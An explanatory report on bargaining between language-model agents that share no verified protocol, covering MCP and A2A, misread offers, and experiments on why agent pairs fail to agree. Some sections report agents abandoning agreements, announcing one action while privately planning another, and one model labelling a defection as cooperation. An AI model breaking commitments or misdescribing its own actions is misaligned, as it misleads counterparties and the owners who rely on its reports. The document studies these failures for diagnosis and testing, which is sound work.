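# Negotiation between AI agents that share no verified communication protocol

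## Bargaining between agents that may read messages differently

In automated negotiation, software agents, each acting for a different person or organisation, try to agree on how to divide something or on the terms of a trade. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, and much of their work has focused on a form in which an agent can only accept the last proposal, make a counterproposal, or end the negotiation. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) surveys that work under the explicit assumption that both agents follow the same protocol.

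The assumption that agents read messages the same way is safe when an organiser writes the rules and every entrant builds to them. It is less safe for agents that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which read and write ordinary prose. Two such agents from different companies can start bargaining in English as soon as one finds the other, even if nobody has checked that they attach the same meaning to a word, or even to a pair of numbers.

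*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a small commercial case. A restaurant's agent urgently needs an ingredient and asks suppliers' agents for quotes; a supplier's agent may suggest a substitute if the item is out of stock. Suppose the restaurant's agent takes "a case" to mean twelve bottles and the supplier's agent takes it to mean six. They can agree on a price per case without noticing that they mean different quantities.

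### The setting and its terms

In the simplest version of the problem, two agents divide a pool of resources. Each has a private utility function, which assigns a number to every possible division according to how much the agent would value it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game for language-model agents in which these numbers come from secret projects. For example, three units of wood and two of stone might earn an agent 50 points, and its partner learns this only if the agent mentions it.

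*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reduces the setting to one item and one price. The buyer has a private ceiling b and the seller a private floor s. If b is at least s, any price between the two leaves neither side worse off than no sale. Neither agent knows whether such a price exists, so a refusal is hard to interpret. The other side may have found the offer too low or misread the message, or no deal may be possible.

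The *no-deal outcome* is what each side gets if the talks fail. An agent that serves its owner well should refuse any deal worse than that.

A *protocol* is a set of rules that specify which messages an agent may send, in what order, what each message means, and what it commits the sender to. Agents that are new to each other can take turns in perfect order and still lack a common rule for what a message means, or for whether "I could live with 60" is a promise.

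Messages differ in how much they commit the sender. *Cheap talk* has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the receiver. A *binding offer* is a proposed division that takes effect if the other side accepts. The bilateral-trade set-up has both, with free text alongside formal price proposals. Yao and colleagues allow only cheap talk. Each agent sends up to five messages, then submits its purchases separately and doesn't have to keep any promises it made.

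An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Many divisions can be Pareto-optimal, including some in which one agent takes everything, so evaluators also use a *welfare function*, which ranks outcomes by combining both sides' payoffs. The most common welfare function is the sum of the payoffs. Others are the smaller of the two payoffs and the product of the two, which the mathematician John Nash made the basis of his theory of bargaining. *Joint efficiency* is the sum of both agents' rewards divided by the largest possible sum.

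Vente and colleagues point out that the sum of two agents' utilities can hide an unfair outcome when the agents measure utility on very different scales. An experimenter avoids this problem by assigning both agents' payoffs on the same point scale, but a company whose agent bargains with a stranger's agent sees only its own side's payoffs.

In *self-play*, a tester runs an agent against a copy of itself or a partner from its own training. In *cross-play*, the partner comes from separate training or a different builder. Copies of one model are likely to interpret messages in the same way, so misunderstandings that would arise between unrelated agents may never occur in self-play. Cross-play is closer to negotiation between agents that share no verified protocol.

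### Delivery, format and meaning

A message between agents can fail at several levels. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides agent communication into three layers: communication, syntactic and semantic. The communication layer covers delivery (the bytes arrive intact and from the right sender), the syntactic layer covers format (the receiver can parse them into the expected fields), and the semantic layer covers meaning (the receiver takes from them what the sender intended). In the paper's example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield can arrive intact and parse without error, but the receiver can still book a flight to Springfield, Massachusetts, instead of Springfield, Illinois.

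Two open standards now carry much of AI agents' traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. In the version released on 28 July 2026, every request carries the protocol version, the client's identity and capabilities, and the tool's name and arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it expects, and reject any request that does not fit.

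A schema guarantees only the format of a message. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a tool named "book_flight". Its schema can require a date and a destination, but it cannot ensure that the caller and the tool use the same definition of what a booking includes.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers how independent agents interact. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and it joined MCP at the foundation in August 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarises it as a few objects. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a message, which may open a task, and the task passes through defined states until it produces a result, called an artifact.

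The designers treat the other agent as opaque. A client can see its card, the messages and the state of the task, but not its model, memory or plans. This is sensible for bargaining, since negotiators don't want to show competitors their reservation prices. But it also means a client can't look inside the other agent, which would be the most direct way to find out how it understood an offer.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the word "negotiate" in its goals, but only in the narrower sense of agreeing whether to exchange text, files or structured data. A message may hold any content. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that nothing in MCP or A2A ensures that a negotiation ends in an efficient outcome, or even in one that both sides should prefer to no deal.

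A2A does more than MCP to help agents agree on what a message means. Yuan and colleagues, who rated 18 protocols from their specifications, rated A2A as explicitly supporting clarifying questions and shared context and partially supporting verification, and MCP as supporting none of the three. An A2A agent that finds a request ambiguous can pause the task and ask, but only if it notices the ambiguity. That is easy with "Springfield", because a broadly trained model will have learned that there are several, but an agent that is confident in a wrong interpretation has no reason to ask.

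A2A also lets developers add rules for a particular trade through extensions, and an agent can require its partner to support an extension before they proceed. The core standard does not define what an offer means, but a bargaining extension could.

### An offer with two readings

Albayaydh and Zhao use a division problem small enough to work by hand, which they also gave to language-model agents in an experiment. There are 100 units each of two goods, A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1. Agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Assume that a failed negotiation gives both nothing, and write a and b for the units of A and B that go to agent 1. Then:

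- agent 1's payoff is 2a + b
- agent 2's payoff is (100 − a) + 2(100 − b), or 300 − a − 2b
- the total is 300 + a − b

The total is largest when a is 100 and b is 0. Agent 1 takes all of A, agent 2 takes all of B, and each gets 200, for a sum of 400. An even split of both goods gives each agent 150, for a sum of 300 and a joint efficiency of 75%. The even split looks fair but is wasteful, because each agent would gain 50 points by switching to the first division. The first division also maximizes the smaller payoff and the product of the payoffs, so two agents that each used a different fairness rule from this list would still pick the same deal, and the only obstacle is communicating the proposal.

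Agent 1 now writes "A 100/0, B 0/100", putting its own share first. Agent 2 assumes that the first number is the recipient's share.

| Division | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer as agent 1 means it | all of A | all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| The offer as agent 2 reads it | all of B | all of A | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Even split | half of each | half of each | 150 | 150 | 300 |

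Agent 2 reads an offer worth 200 to it as worth 100. It would get 150 from an even split, so it has a good reason to refuse the best deal available. The message arrived, and any parser would have accepted it, because the numbers for each good add up to 100 on either reading.

Further bargaining may not help. Suppose agent 1 starts from the even split and moves in steps towards the efficient division, proposing to take x units of A and give agent 2 x units of B, with x rising from 50 to 100. Each offer is worth 100 + x to agent 2, but agent 2 reads it as worth 200 − x. Agent 2 therefore sees each improvement as a loss of the same size, and if it tracks its partner's concessions, it would conclude that agent 1 was hardening its position.

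Agent 2 might propose the efficient division itself. If it writes as it reads, with the receiver's share first, its proposal comes out as "A 100/0, B 0/100", the very string it has just turned down. Agent 1 takes this as a demand for all of A and refuses in its turn. (An agent that noticed the coincidence would have a useful clue.)

An offer of "50/50" for each good is the only one that both agents are sure to read the same way, because it means the same thing whichever agent's share is listed first. If the agents agree on this split, neither they nor anyone observing them learns whether they share a notation.

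Accepting the deal can be worse than refusing it. Near a deadline, agent 2 might accept because 100 points is better than nothing. Both agents would then expect all of A and none of B. If each claims what it believes it has won, they claim 200 units of A in total, but only 100 exist. Under the rules of the game that Yao and colleagues built, a claim beyond the supply cancels the round and both get zero. If an outside system carries out the deal instead, each agent gets 200 points if the system's programmer shared the sender's reading, or 100 if the programmer shared the receiver's.

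Specifying whose share each number referred to would have prevented this misunderstanding. The message schema that Albayaydh and Zhao propose for bargaining over A2A does this by defining each number in an offer as the "share to sender". This works well for quantities, provided both agents fill in and read the field that way. It is harder to see how a schema could do the same for words like "urgent" or "flexible", which agents in a free-text negotiation will use all the time.

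### Four causes of failure

The offer was misread because the agents did not share a *convention*, an arbitrary link between signal and meaning that works only if both sides use it. "Receiver's share first" would have worked just as well as "own share first" if both agents had followed it. People repair such mismatches through *grounding*, the back-and-forth by which two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Here, the question "So I get all of B?" would have been enough to clear up the misreading.

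A mismatch can last much longer when the words are vaguer. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. The first agent means any cause for concern, but the second takes it to mean only severe ones, and both believe they are applying the same policy. The paper proposes testing words before relying on them. A *certified term* is a word that two agents have tested in this way and agreed on, within a stated error rate.

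Even a perfectly shared vocabulary doesn't give an agent a reason to use it honestly. In the example, agent 1 does well with all of A, but it would do better with all of A and 25 units of B. It would then get 225 points and agent 2 would get 150, which is no more than agent 2 would get from an even split. So agent 1 has a motive to exaggerate how much it needs B. If agent 2 expects this, it has a motive to ignore whatever agent 1 says about its needs, and then those messages carry no information, however clear they are.

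The agents may also understand and believe each other and still want different divisions on principle. The two-good example hides this because its numbers are symmetrical. If agent 1's values change to 4 for A and 3 for B, the rule "maximise the sum" gives agent 1 everything, 700 points to 0. The rule "make the smaller payoff as large as possible" gives agent 1 only 60 units of A, and each side gets 240 points. Both rules have respectable defenders. A *normative disagreement* is a clash between agents that follow different, individually reasonable principles for dividing a gain. Through better communication, the agents will learn exactly what they disagree about, but they will not settle it.

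Finally, an agreement has to hold until the agents act on it. When messages are not binding, an agent can accept one division and then claim another, either because it planned to all along or because it lost track of which proposal was final. Binding offers prevent this, but they also commit the agents to the results of any earlier misreading.

Different problems can lead to the same rejection. If agent 2 rejects "A 100/0, B 0/100", it may have misread the offer, be holding out for some of A as well, or distrust any division that gives one side all of a good. Each problem needs a different fix, but an observer can't tell which one occurred from a log that records only "rejected".

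## Finding out why agents fail to agree

A tester can separate the possible causes of a failed negotiation by running the same bargaining problem several times, changing one condition each time, and seeing which change makes the failure go away. Yao and colleagues designed their game for this purpose. They compare a pair of agents that can talk with a single agent that knows everything, a pair that cannot talk, and a pair that can see each other's private projects.

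### The game

A game lasts four rounds. In each round, two agents buy from a shared supply of 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold (the names change from game to game). Wood costs 1 per unit, stone 1.5 and gold 3. Each agent has three private projects and 18 to spend on at most two kinds of resource. Leftover money is worth nothing. Each agent can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases. If their combined order exceeds the supply, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, both score zero. After each round, each agent sees what the other bought but not what it earned.

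The researchers measure goal conflict by dividing the largest total the two agents can earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1 means that both can have their best result at once. In one scenario, the ratio is 0.54 because both agents need stone. Agent 1 earns 9 points from every 3 stone. Agent 2 earns 9 points from 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points from 2 stone. Either agent could earn 27 points alone, for a sum of 54, but there is only enough stone for a joint total of 29.

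| Stone bought by agent 1 / agent 2 | Points to agent 1 | Points to agent 2 | Joint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 0 (agent 2 buys gold instead) | 27 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 / 4 | 18 | 9 | 93% |
| 5 / 5 | 9 | 13 | 76% |
| 10 / 4 (overdraw) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the study, a division is optimal only if the agents earn a combined 29 points. But each agent is told to maximise its own reward, so one that would get 2 points has a good reason to refuse. When goals conflict this sharply, failing to reach the optimum is not always a failure of communication. The agents could take turns getting the large share, which would give each an average of 14.5 points a round, but they hardly ever did. When the projects stayed the same throughout, the higher reward switched sides every round in only 2.2% of games.

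The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI and Qwen 3.5 Flash from Alibaba. Yao and colleagues tested every same-model and mixed pairing at conflict ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They also varied whether an agent kept the same partner and whether the projects changed between rounds. They ran ten games in each condition, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

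The agents reached the best total at least once in 81.7% of games. They overdrew in 15.7% of rounds overall, and the rate ranged from 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible to 24.7% when their goals conflicted most.

### One agent with all the information

Before blaming the conversation for a failed negotiation, a tester should check that each model can solve the problem by itself. Yao and colleagues gave each model both sides' projects and asked it for the best joint division. They kept only the scenarios that every model solved on its first attempt.

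The models' perfect record on this test therefore results from how the researchers chose the scenarios. The test is still useful because if a pair fails on a scenario that each agent can solve alone, the sums were not too hard. However, an agent may be able to do the sums from a tidy list but not from facts that arrive piecemeal during an argument.

Sun, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), using 11 models and 32 kinds of puzzle. They gave one agent the whole puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them talk. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and the strongest lost some too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports the same pattern in programming, where two agents did worse together than one did alone.

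In the puzzles, both agents wanted the same answer, so neither had a reason to bluff or hold out. A tester can do the same with two negotiating agents by giving them a single shared score. If they still fail to agree, their conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation.

### A pair that cannot talk

Next, the tester removes the conversation. In Yao and colleagues' silent version, each agent sees its own projects and goes straight to buying. After each round, it still learns what the other agent bought.

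| Conflict ratio | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sharpest conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% |

These numbers rule out the idea that the agents ignored or couldn't understand each other's messages. Most of the benefit of talking under conflict came from avoiding overdraws. At a ratio of 0.5, silent pairs stayed within the supply in only 21.8% of rounds, compared with 69.5% for talking pairs. However, the researchers ran far fewer silent games, and only with two copies of the same model, so the comparison doesn't show how much talking helps agents from different companies.

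Even compatible agents gained from talking. Several plans may suit each agent, but some combinations of plans exceed the supply, so the agents have to agree on one that doesn't. Yao and colleagues work out that this takes at least three messages: one agent describes its projects, the other proposes a division, and the first checks it and replies.

A test that allows too little communication can make communication look useless. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash around a table with five forks, where each agent needs two forks to eat. If each grabs one and holds on to it, nobody eats. The group got stuck this way in 90.0% of runs without messages and in 86.7% with one round of messages before each move. With three rounds of messages, it never got stuck in 20 runs.

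### A pair with nothing hidden

If talk helps but the agents still miss good deals, perhaps they have not told each other enough. To test this, Yao and colleagues included both sides' full project lists in each agent's instructions before the conversation began. They ran 120 such games, all between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and used a language model to label problems in the transcripts. One label, "misaligned mental models", means that the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the rules, each other's needs or what is feasible.

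| Share of rounds, except for joint efficiency | Projects private | Projects disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Overdraws | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Best joint total reached | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Abandoned agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosure almost eliminated misunderstandings about the task and made equal splits rarer, so missing information probably caused much of both. It hardly changed how often agents agreed on one thing and did another. Disclosure also doubled the rate of stubborn anchoring. Agents repeated their previous division in 46.7% of correctable rounds (those with no overdraw but a total below the best), up from 23.1%. With all the information available from the start, they seem to have settled on a plan early and stopped looking for a better one.

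Shared project names may explain part of the fall in misaligned mental models. Each agent had private projects called "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c". In one transcript, an agent says that project_c requires two stone, and its partner replies that project_c needs five gold. Each is right about its own project but assumes its list applies to both agents. Seeing both lists would clear this up immediately. The study doesn't separate this confusion from other misunderstandings, so the drop from 37.5% to 1.0% may overstate how much disclosure would help agents whose project names don't overlap.

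The choice of pair is also a problem. Yao and colleagues describe Qwen and GPT-5 Mini as the weakest mixed pair under sharp conflict, which would make this a demanding test, but their own results show lower efficiency for Qwen and Sonnet (63.8%) than for Qwen and GPT-5 Mini (74.0%).

A company can't usually insert a stranger's private data into its own agent's instructions, but it can tell its agent to share information and ask for it. In 20 games between Qwen and Sonnet under sharp conflict, the researchers told both agents to describe their projects first, and overdraws fell from 28.7% to 17.5% of rounds. Telling the agents instead to reason about each other's goals lowered the share of rounds with the best total from 20.7% to 16.3%.

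An independent experiment supports the view that knowing what a partner wants is not enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a Qwen model bargain over ten terms of a car sale. In some runs, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities, and their private reasoning showed that they took it in. But when only the seller had the list, it used the list to choose what to concede and got little in return. The seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale from 0 (walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal), while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

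### Accepting too soon

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding as a two-phase process in which a speaker presents something and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. A nod or an "OK" is weak evidence. Two agents dividing scarce stone need stronger evidence, such as the listener repeating the content back, because that would reveal a mistake.

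Sun and colleagues used this theory to sort the failures in their puzzles. Unsuccessful pairs tended to make claims that neither side's information supported, fail to ask for missing facts, answer without combining both sides' information, and accept a partner's answer without checking it. Adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each problem, recovered about 38% of the loss. *PARLEY* (2026) describes a cooperative puzzle in which a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents declared a perfect match and blamed the tool.

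Agents that accept too soon often settle on an equal split, which sounds fair and spares them from explaining what they need. In 12.5% of Yao and colleagues' rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best total. In the stone scenario, for example, splitting the stone five and five leaves agent 1 with two units it cannot use.

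An agent may also defer to the first proposal it hears. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, usually in its first message, before it could know what the other needed. In the opening round, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and about 40% of those deals missed the best total. Sonnet accepted 44% of proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar effect in the car negotiations, where the final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

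Agents are more likely to repeat a deal that worked than one that failed. Yao and colleagues found 339 rounds in which agents with unchanged projects avoided an overdraw but could have done better. The agents had repeated their previous division in 29.2% of these rounds, compared with 0.6% after an overdraw. The difference makes sense because agents can tell that a score of zero is a failure, but can't tell from a score of 22 that 29 was possible.

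A tester can check for anchoring by wiping one agent's memory between rounds. This cut the repetition rate from 40.7% to 15.9%, but the agents also lost what they had learned about each other. As a result, the share of rounds with the best total fell by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 7.7 for Qwen, though Sonnet did slightly better.

### Lost commitments and broken promises

Sometimes the agents reach a good agreement and then don't carry it out. In one of Yao and colleagues' transcripts from the stone scenario above, a Qwen agent proposed to take 6 stone and some gold and to leave 4 stone for its partner, a Sonnet agent. Sonnet repeated the quantities, checked that they added up to 10 and submitted its purchase, which was strong evidence of understanding. The deal was worth 27 of a possible 29 points. Qwen then worked out that 10 stone would earn it 27 points instead of 18. It announced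 that it would buy all 10 and suggested that Sonnet use "the remaining stone". Their orders came to 14 stone, and both agents scored zero.

In another game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. The partner accepted and submitted its order. The first agent then replanned its purchase from scratch. In its private reasoning, it mentioned the stone they had discussed but not the 2 wood it had promised to leave. It bought all 10 wood, and again both scored zero.

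These agents probably weren't cheating in any calculated way. In both games the partner had already placed its order, so taking more than the agreed share could only cause an overdraw, and an agent that remembered the deal would have known this. A tester can apply the same reasoning to other cases. An agent may have defected deliberately if breaking the agreement would have benefited it as long as its partner kept to the deal, but if breaking it was bound to hurt both sides, the agent more likely lost track of the agreement.

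In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded intentions more directly. Groups of five agents played repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. But in a game where one player must make a sacrifice for the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches appeared in its private plan.

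This method has weaknesses. Asking the agent separately what it plans to do and what it will say may suggest to it that the two can differ. Breaking an announcement is also not always selfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited everybody.

Agents may also disagree about whether an announcement is a promise. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the restaurant game, Llama averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama acted as if the others' announcements were binding, while the Claude agents acted as if announcements were not, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

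An agent can mislabel its own action. *From Apology to Action* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.5, describes a game in which Claude called an option "cooperation" when the rules made it defection. In another game, Claude proposed cooperating and then defected while its partner cooperated. Both would look like broken promises to someone who compared only Claude's words with its actions.

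### Why a different partner can help

Yao and colleagues found that, under the sharpest conflict, two of the three pairs of different models bargained more smoothly than two copies of the same model.

| Pair | Overdraws, ratio 0.5 | Best total reached, ratio 0.5 | Joint efficiency, ratio 0.5 | Joint efficiency, ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 22.7% | 38.4% | 68.2% | 94.0% |
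| Sonnet with itself | 30.0% | 27.5% | 63.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen with itself | 38.8% | 32.5% | 56.8% | 76.1% |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 34.4% | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen | 16.9% | 31.9% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 29.4% | 21.9% | 63.8% | 85.1% |

The mixed pairs gained by avoiding overdraws. They did not find the best total more often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini did. They probably overdrew less because two copies of a model tend to choose the same plan and try to take the same resource, while different models are more likely to choose different resources.

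Experiments without messages support this explanation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in one-shot games. Most did well when both players had to choose the same action, but several small models came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different ones. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, so the problem may shrink as models improve. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical agents picked the same target, collided, corrected themselves in the same way and collided again.

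Differences in bargaining habits might also contribute. Sonnet accepted proposals about twice as often as GPT-5 Mini, and a pair will collide less if one side tends to yield. Nobody has tested whether this explains the result. If it does, the pair's efficiency may come at the expense of the more yielding agent's owner, which a joint score would hide. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found large differences in how agents split the gains from supply-chain bargaining. Gemini 3 Pro split the gains almost evenly with a copy of itself, but took 66.7% of them as a buyer facing other companies' models.

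With less conflict, the advantage of a different partner mostly disappears, and skill matters more. At a ratio of 1, GPT-5 Mini did worse with Qwen than with itself. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored between the two models' own results.

### How far the results apply

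All the agents in Yao and colleagues' game used English, read the same rules and submitted orders in the same format. So apart from the clash over project names, the study provides little evidence about agents that use words differently. It is better evidence that agents can fail to agree even when they share a language.

The transcript labels are less reliable than the scores. The researchers compared the automated labels with human ones on just 40 rounds. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for misaligned mental models and 0.63 for abandoned agreements. The definition of an abandoned agreement is also broad enough that an agent that says it is "leaning toward" stone and then buys something else can count as having broken a commitment.

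The models are no longer the strongest available, and Yao and colleagues did not test any company's flagship. Sun and colleagues found that the penalty for working in pairs shrank steadily as models became more capable, so current systems probably do better than these percentages suggest. But the types of failure have not gone away, because the mismatches between words and actions in *From Apology to Action* come from later models. A tester should rerun the comparisons on the agents in question rather than rely on the published rates.

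### From pattern to likely cause

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the information also fails | The problem is too hard for the model | Try a simpler problem or a stronger model |
| The pair fails with separate scores but succeeds with a shared one | Conflicting interests or ideas of fairness | Look at what each side would have earned from the deals it refused |
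| Talking pairs do no better than silent ones | The messages carry no useful information, or there are too few of them | Allow more rounds of messages |
| Disclosing both sides' needs solves the problem | Missing or misunderstood information | Have each agent state its needs and repeat the other's back |
| Both ask for equal amounts despite different needs | An equal split as a shortcut | Disclose both sides' needs and see whether the split changes |
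| The agents repeat a mediocre deal, even after disclosure | Anchoring | Clear one agent's memory between rounds |
| They agree on a division, then one takes more | A lost commitment, deliberate defection, or different views of what counts as a promise | Compare the private plan, the message and the action, and ask whether the change could have paid off |
| Two copies collide but two different models don't | Both copies prefer the same plan | Give the copies different roles or change the partner |

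## Whether the agents have reason to say anything informative

If agents do no better with messages than without them, the sender may have an incentive to keep the truth from the receiver. In that case, fixing the language, for example by defining terms more carefully, won't help.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, thinks the two are equally likely. It wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe what she tells it. But suppose the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability. "My ability is high" is still a clear English sentence, but it carries no information, because she would say it in either case.

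A builder can run the same check on an agent's messages before collecting any transcripts. For each thing the sender might privately know, the builder asks whether the sender would do better if the receiver believed the truth.

An agent can also refuse to answer. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, she gets that task, which is worth 2 to her. If she misleads Rayco, she gets the wrong task, which is worth 1. But if she says nothing, Rayco's best choice is to hire her as a manager and let her pick the task, and that job is worth 3 to her. A negotiating agent that is asked for its priorities may likewise do best by staying quiet, even if it has no reason to lie.

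### Babbling

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a *babbling equilibrium*, the sender's messages have no connection to what it knows, and the receiver ignores them. The sender gains nothing by being informative because the receiver isn't listening, and the receiver gains nothing by listening because the messages are uninformative.

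Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the two sides want the same thing. Sally could babble even if she and Rayco agree about which job suits her, and Rayco would then always give her the undemanding job. So messages that have no effect don't prove that the agents' interests conflict.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. They also cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than is theoretically possible for rational players with private information, apparently because some of them told the truth when they could have gained by lying.

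Language-model agents have learned from human text, so they probably also start from the usual meanings. Agents that have to invent a code from arbitrary symbols start out babbling, because their symbols mean nothing at first, and they have to learn to give them meaning.

### How much a biased sender can say

Most negotiators' interests partly overlap. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what is still the standard model of this case. A sender observes a number x, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. It sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)², so it wants y to equal x. The sender's payoff is −(y − x − b)², so it wants y to equal x + b. Both sides know b, the sender's bias.

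For example, x might be the share of a warehouse that the sender's goods need. The receiver wants to allot exactly that much, and the sender wants a little more.

The receiver can't trust exact reports in this model. If it believed them, the sender would report x + b. If it subtracted b to correct for this, the sender would report x + 2b. Vague messages can be credible because a sender that can only say "small", "medium" or "large" can only exaggerate by moving up a whole category, which may get it more than it wants.

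In an equilibrium of this kind, the messages divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the receiver responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred outcome, x + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

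Suppose there are N intervals and the lowest has length d. The lengths are then d, d + 4b, d + 8b and so on, which add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must equal 1 and d must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1. Four messages give 1.2, which is above 1, so the sender can convey at most three distinct messages. Each interval is 0.2 longer than the last.

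| Message | True value of x | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Large | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A sender with x = 0.10 wants 0.15. Saying "small" gets it 0.067 and saying "medium" gets it 0.300, so the honest message, "small", gets it closer to 0.15. This rough code reduces the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 with no information to 0.016, and it reduces the sender's average loss by the same amount.

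A sender with a bias of 1/100 can use up to seven distinct messages, but once the bias reaches 1/4, its messages carry no information. A bargaining protocol that asks agents to rate their need from 1 to 100 therefore won't get a hundred levels of information from a sender that wants more than its fair share. The model also assumes that agents know each other's bias, whereas agents from different companies have to guess it.

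### What changes in bargaining

When a buyer haggles over one item, the bias is hard to overcome, because every buyer wants a lower price. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that talking before the seller posts a final price for a single good can't make either side better off.

One of their examples shows why. The buyer's value is $100 with probability 5%, $50 with probability 30% and $10 with probability 65%. The seller's cost is $0 with probability 60% and $40 otherwise. Without talk, the seller charges $50. Suppose the buyer proposes a code in which "A" means its value is $100 or $10 and "B" means its value is $50. If the seller believed this, it would charge $50 after hearing B. After hearing A, it would charge $10 if its cost was $0 and $100 if its cost was $40. The seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected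 surplus from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a value of $50 would get no surplus by saying B and an average of $24 by saying A. The seller can work this out, so it ignores the code.

In real bargaining, both sides also want to avoid deadlock. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that this makes honest talk possible. An agent with a lot to gain from a deal may admit that it is keen, accepting a worse price for a better chance of agreement. An agent with little to gain has no reason to pretend to be keen.

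*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found this trade-off in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than other items did but were 15–25% more likely to sell. According to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020), earlier researchers had attributed the lower offers to psychological bias and advised sellers to avoid round numbers. Under the cheap-talk explanation, a round price is a sensible way for a seller to signal impatience.

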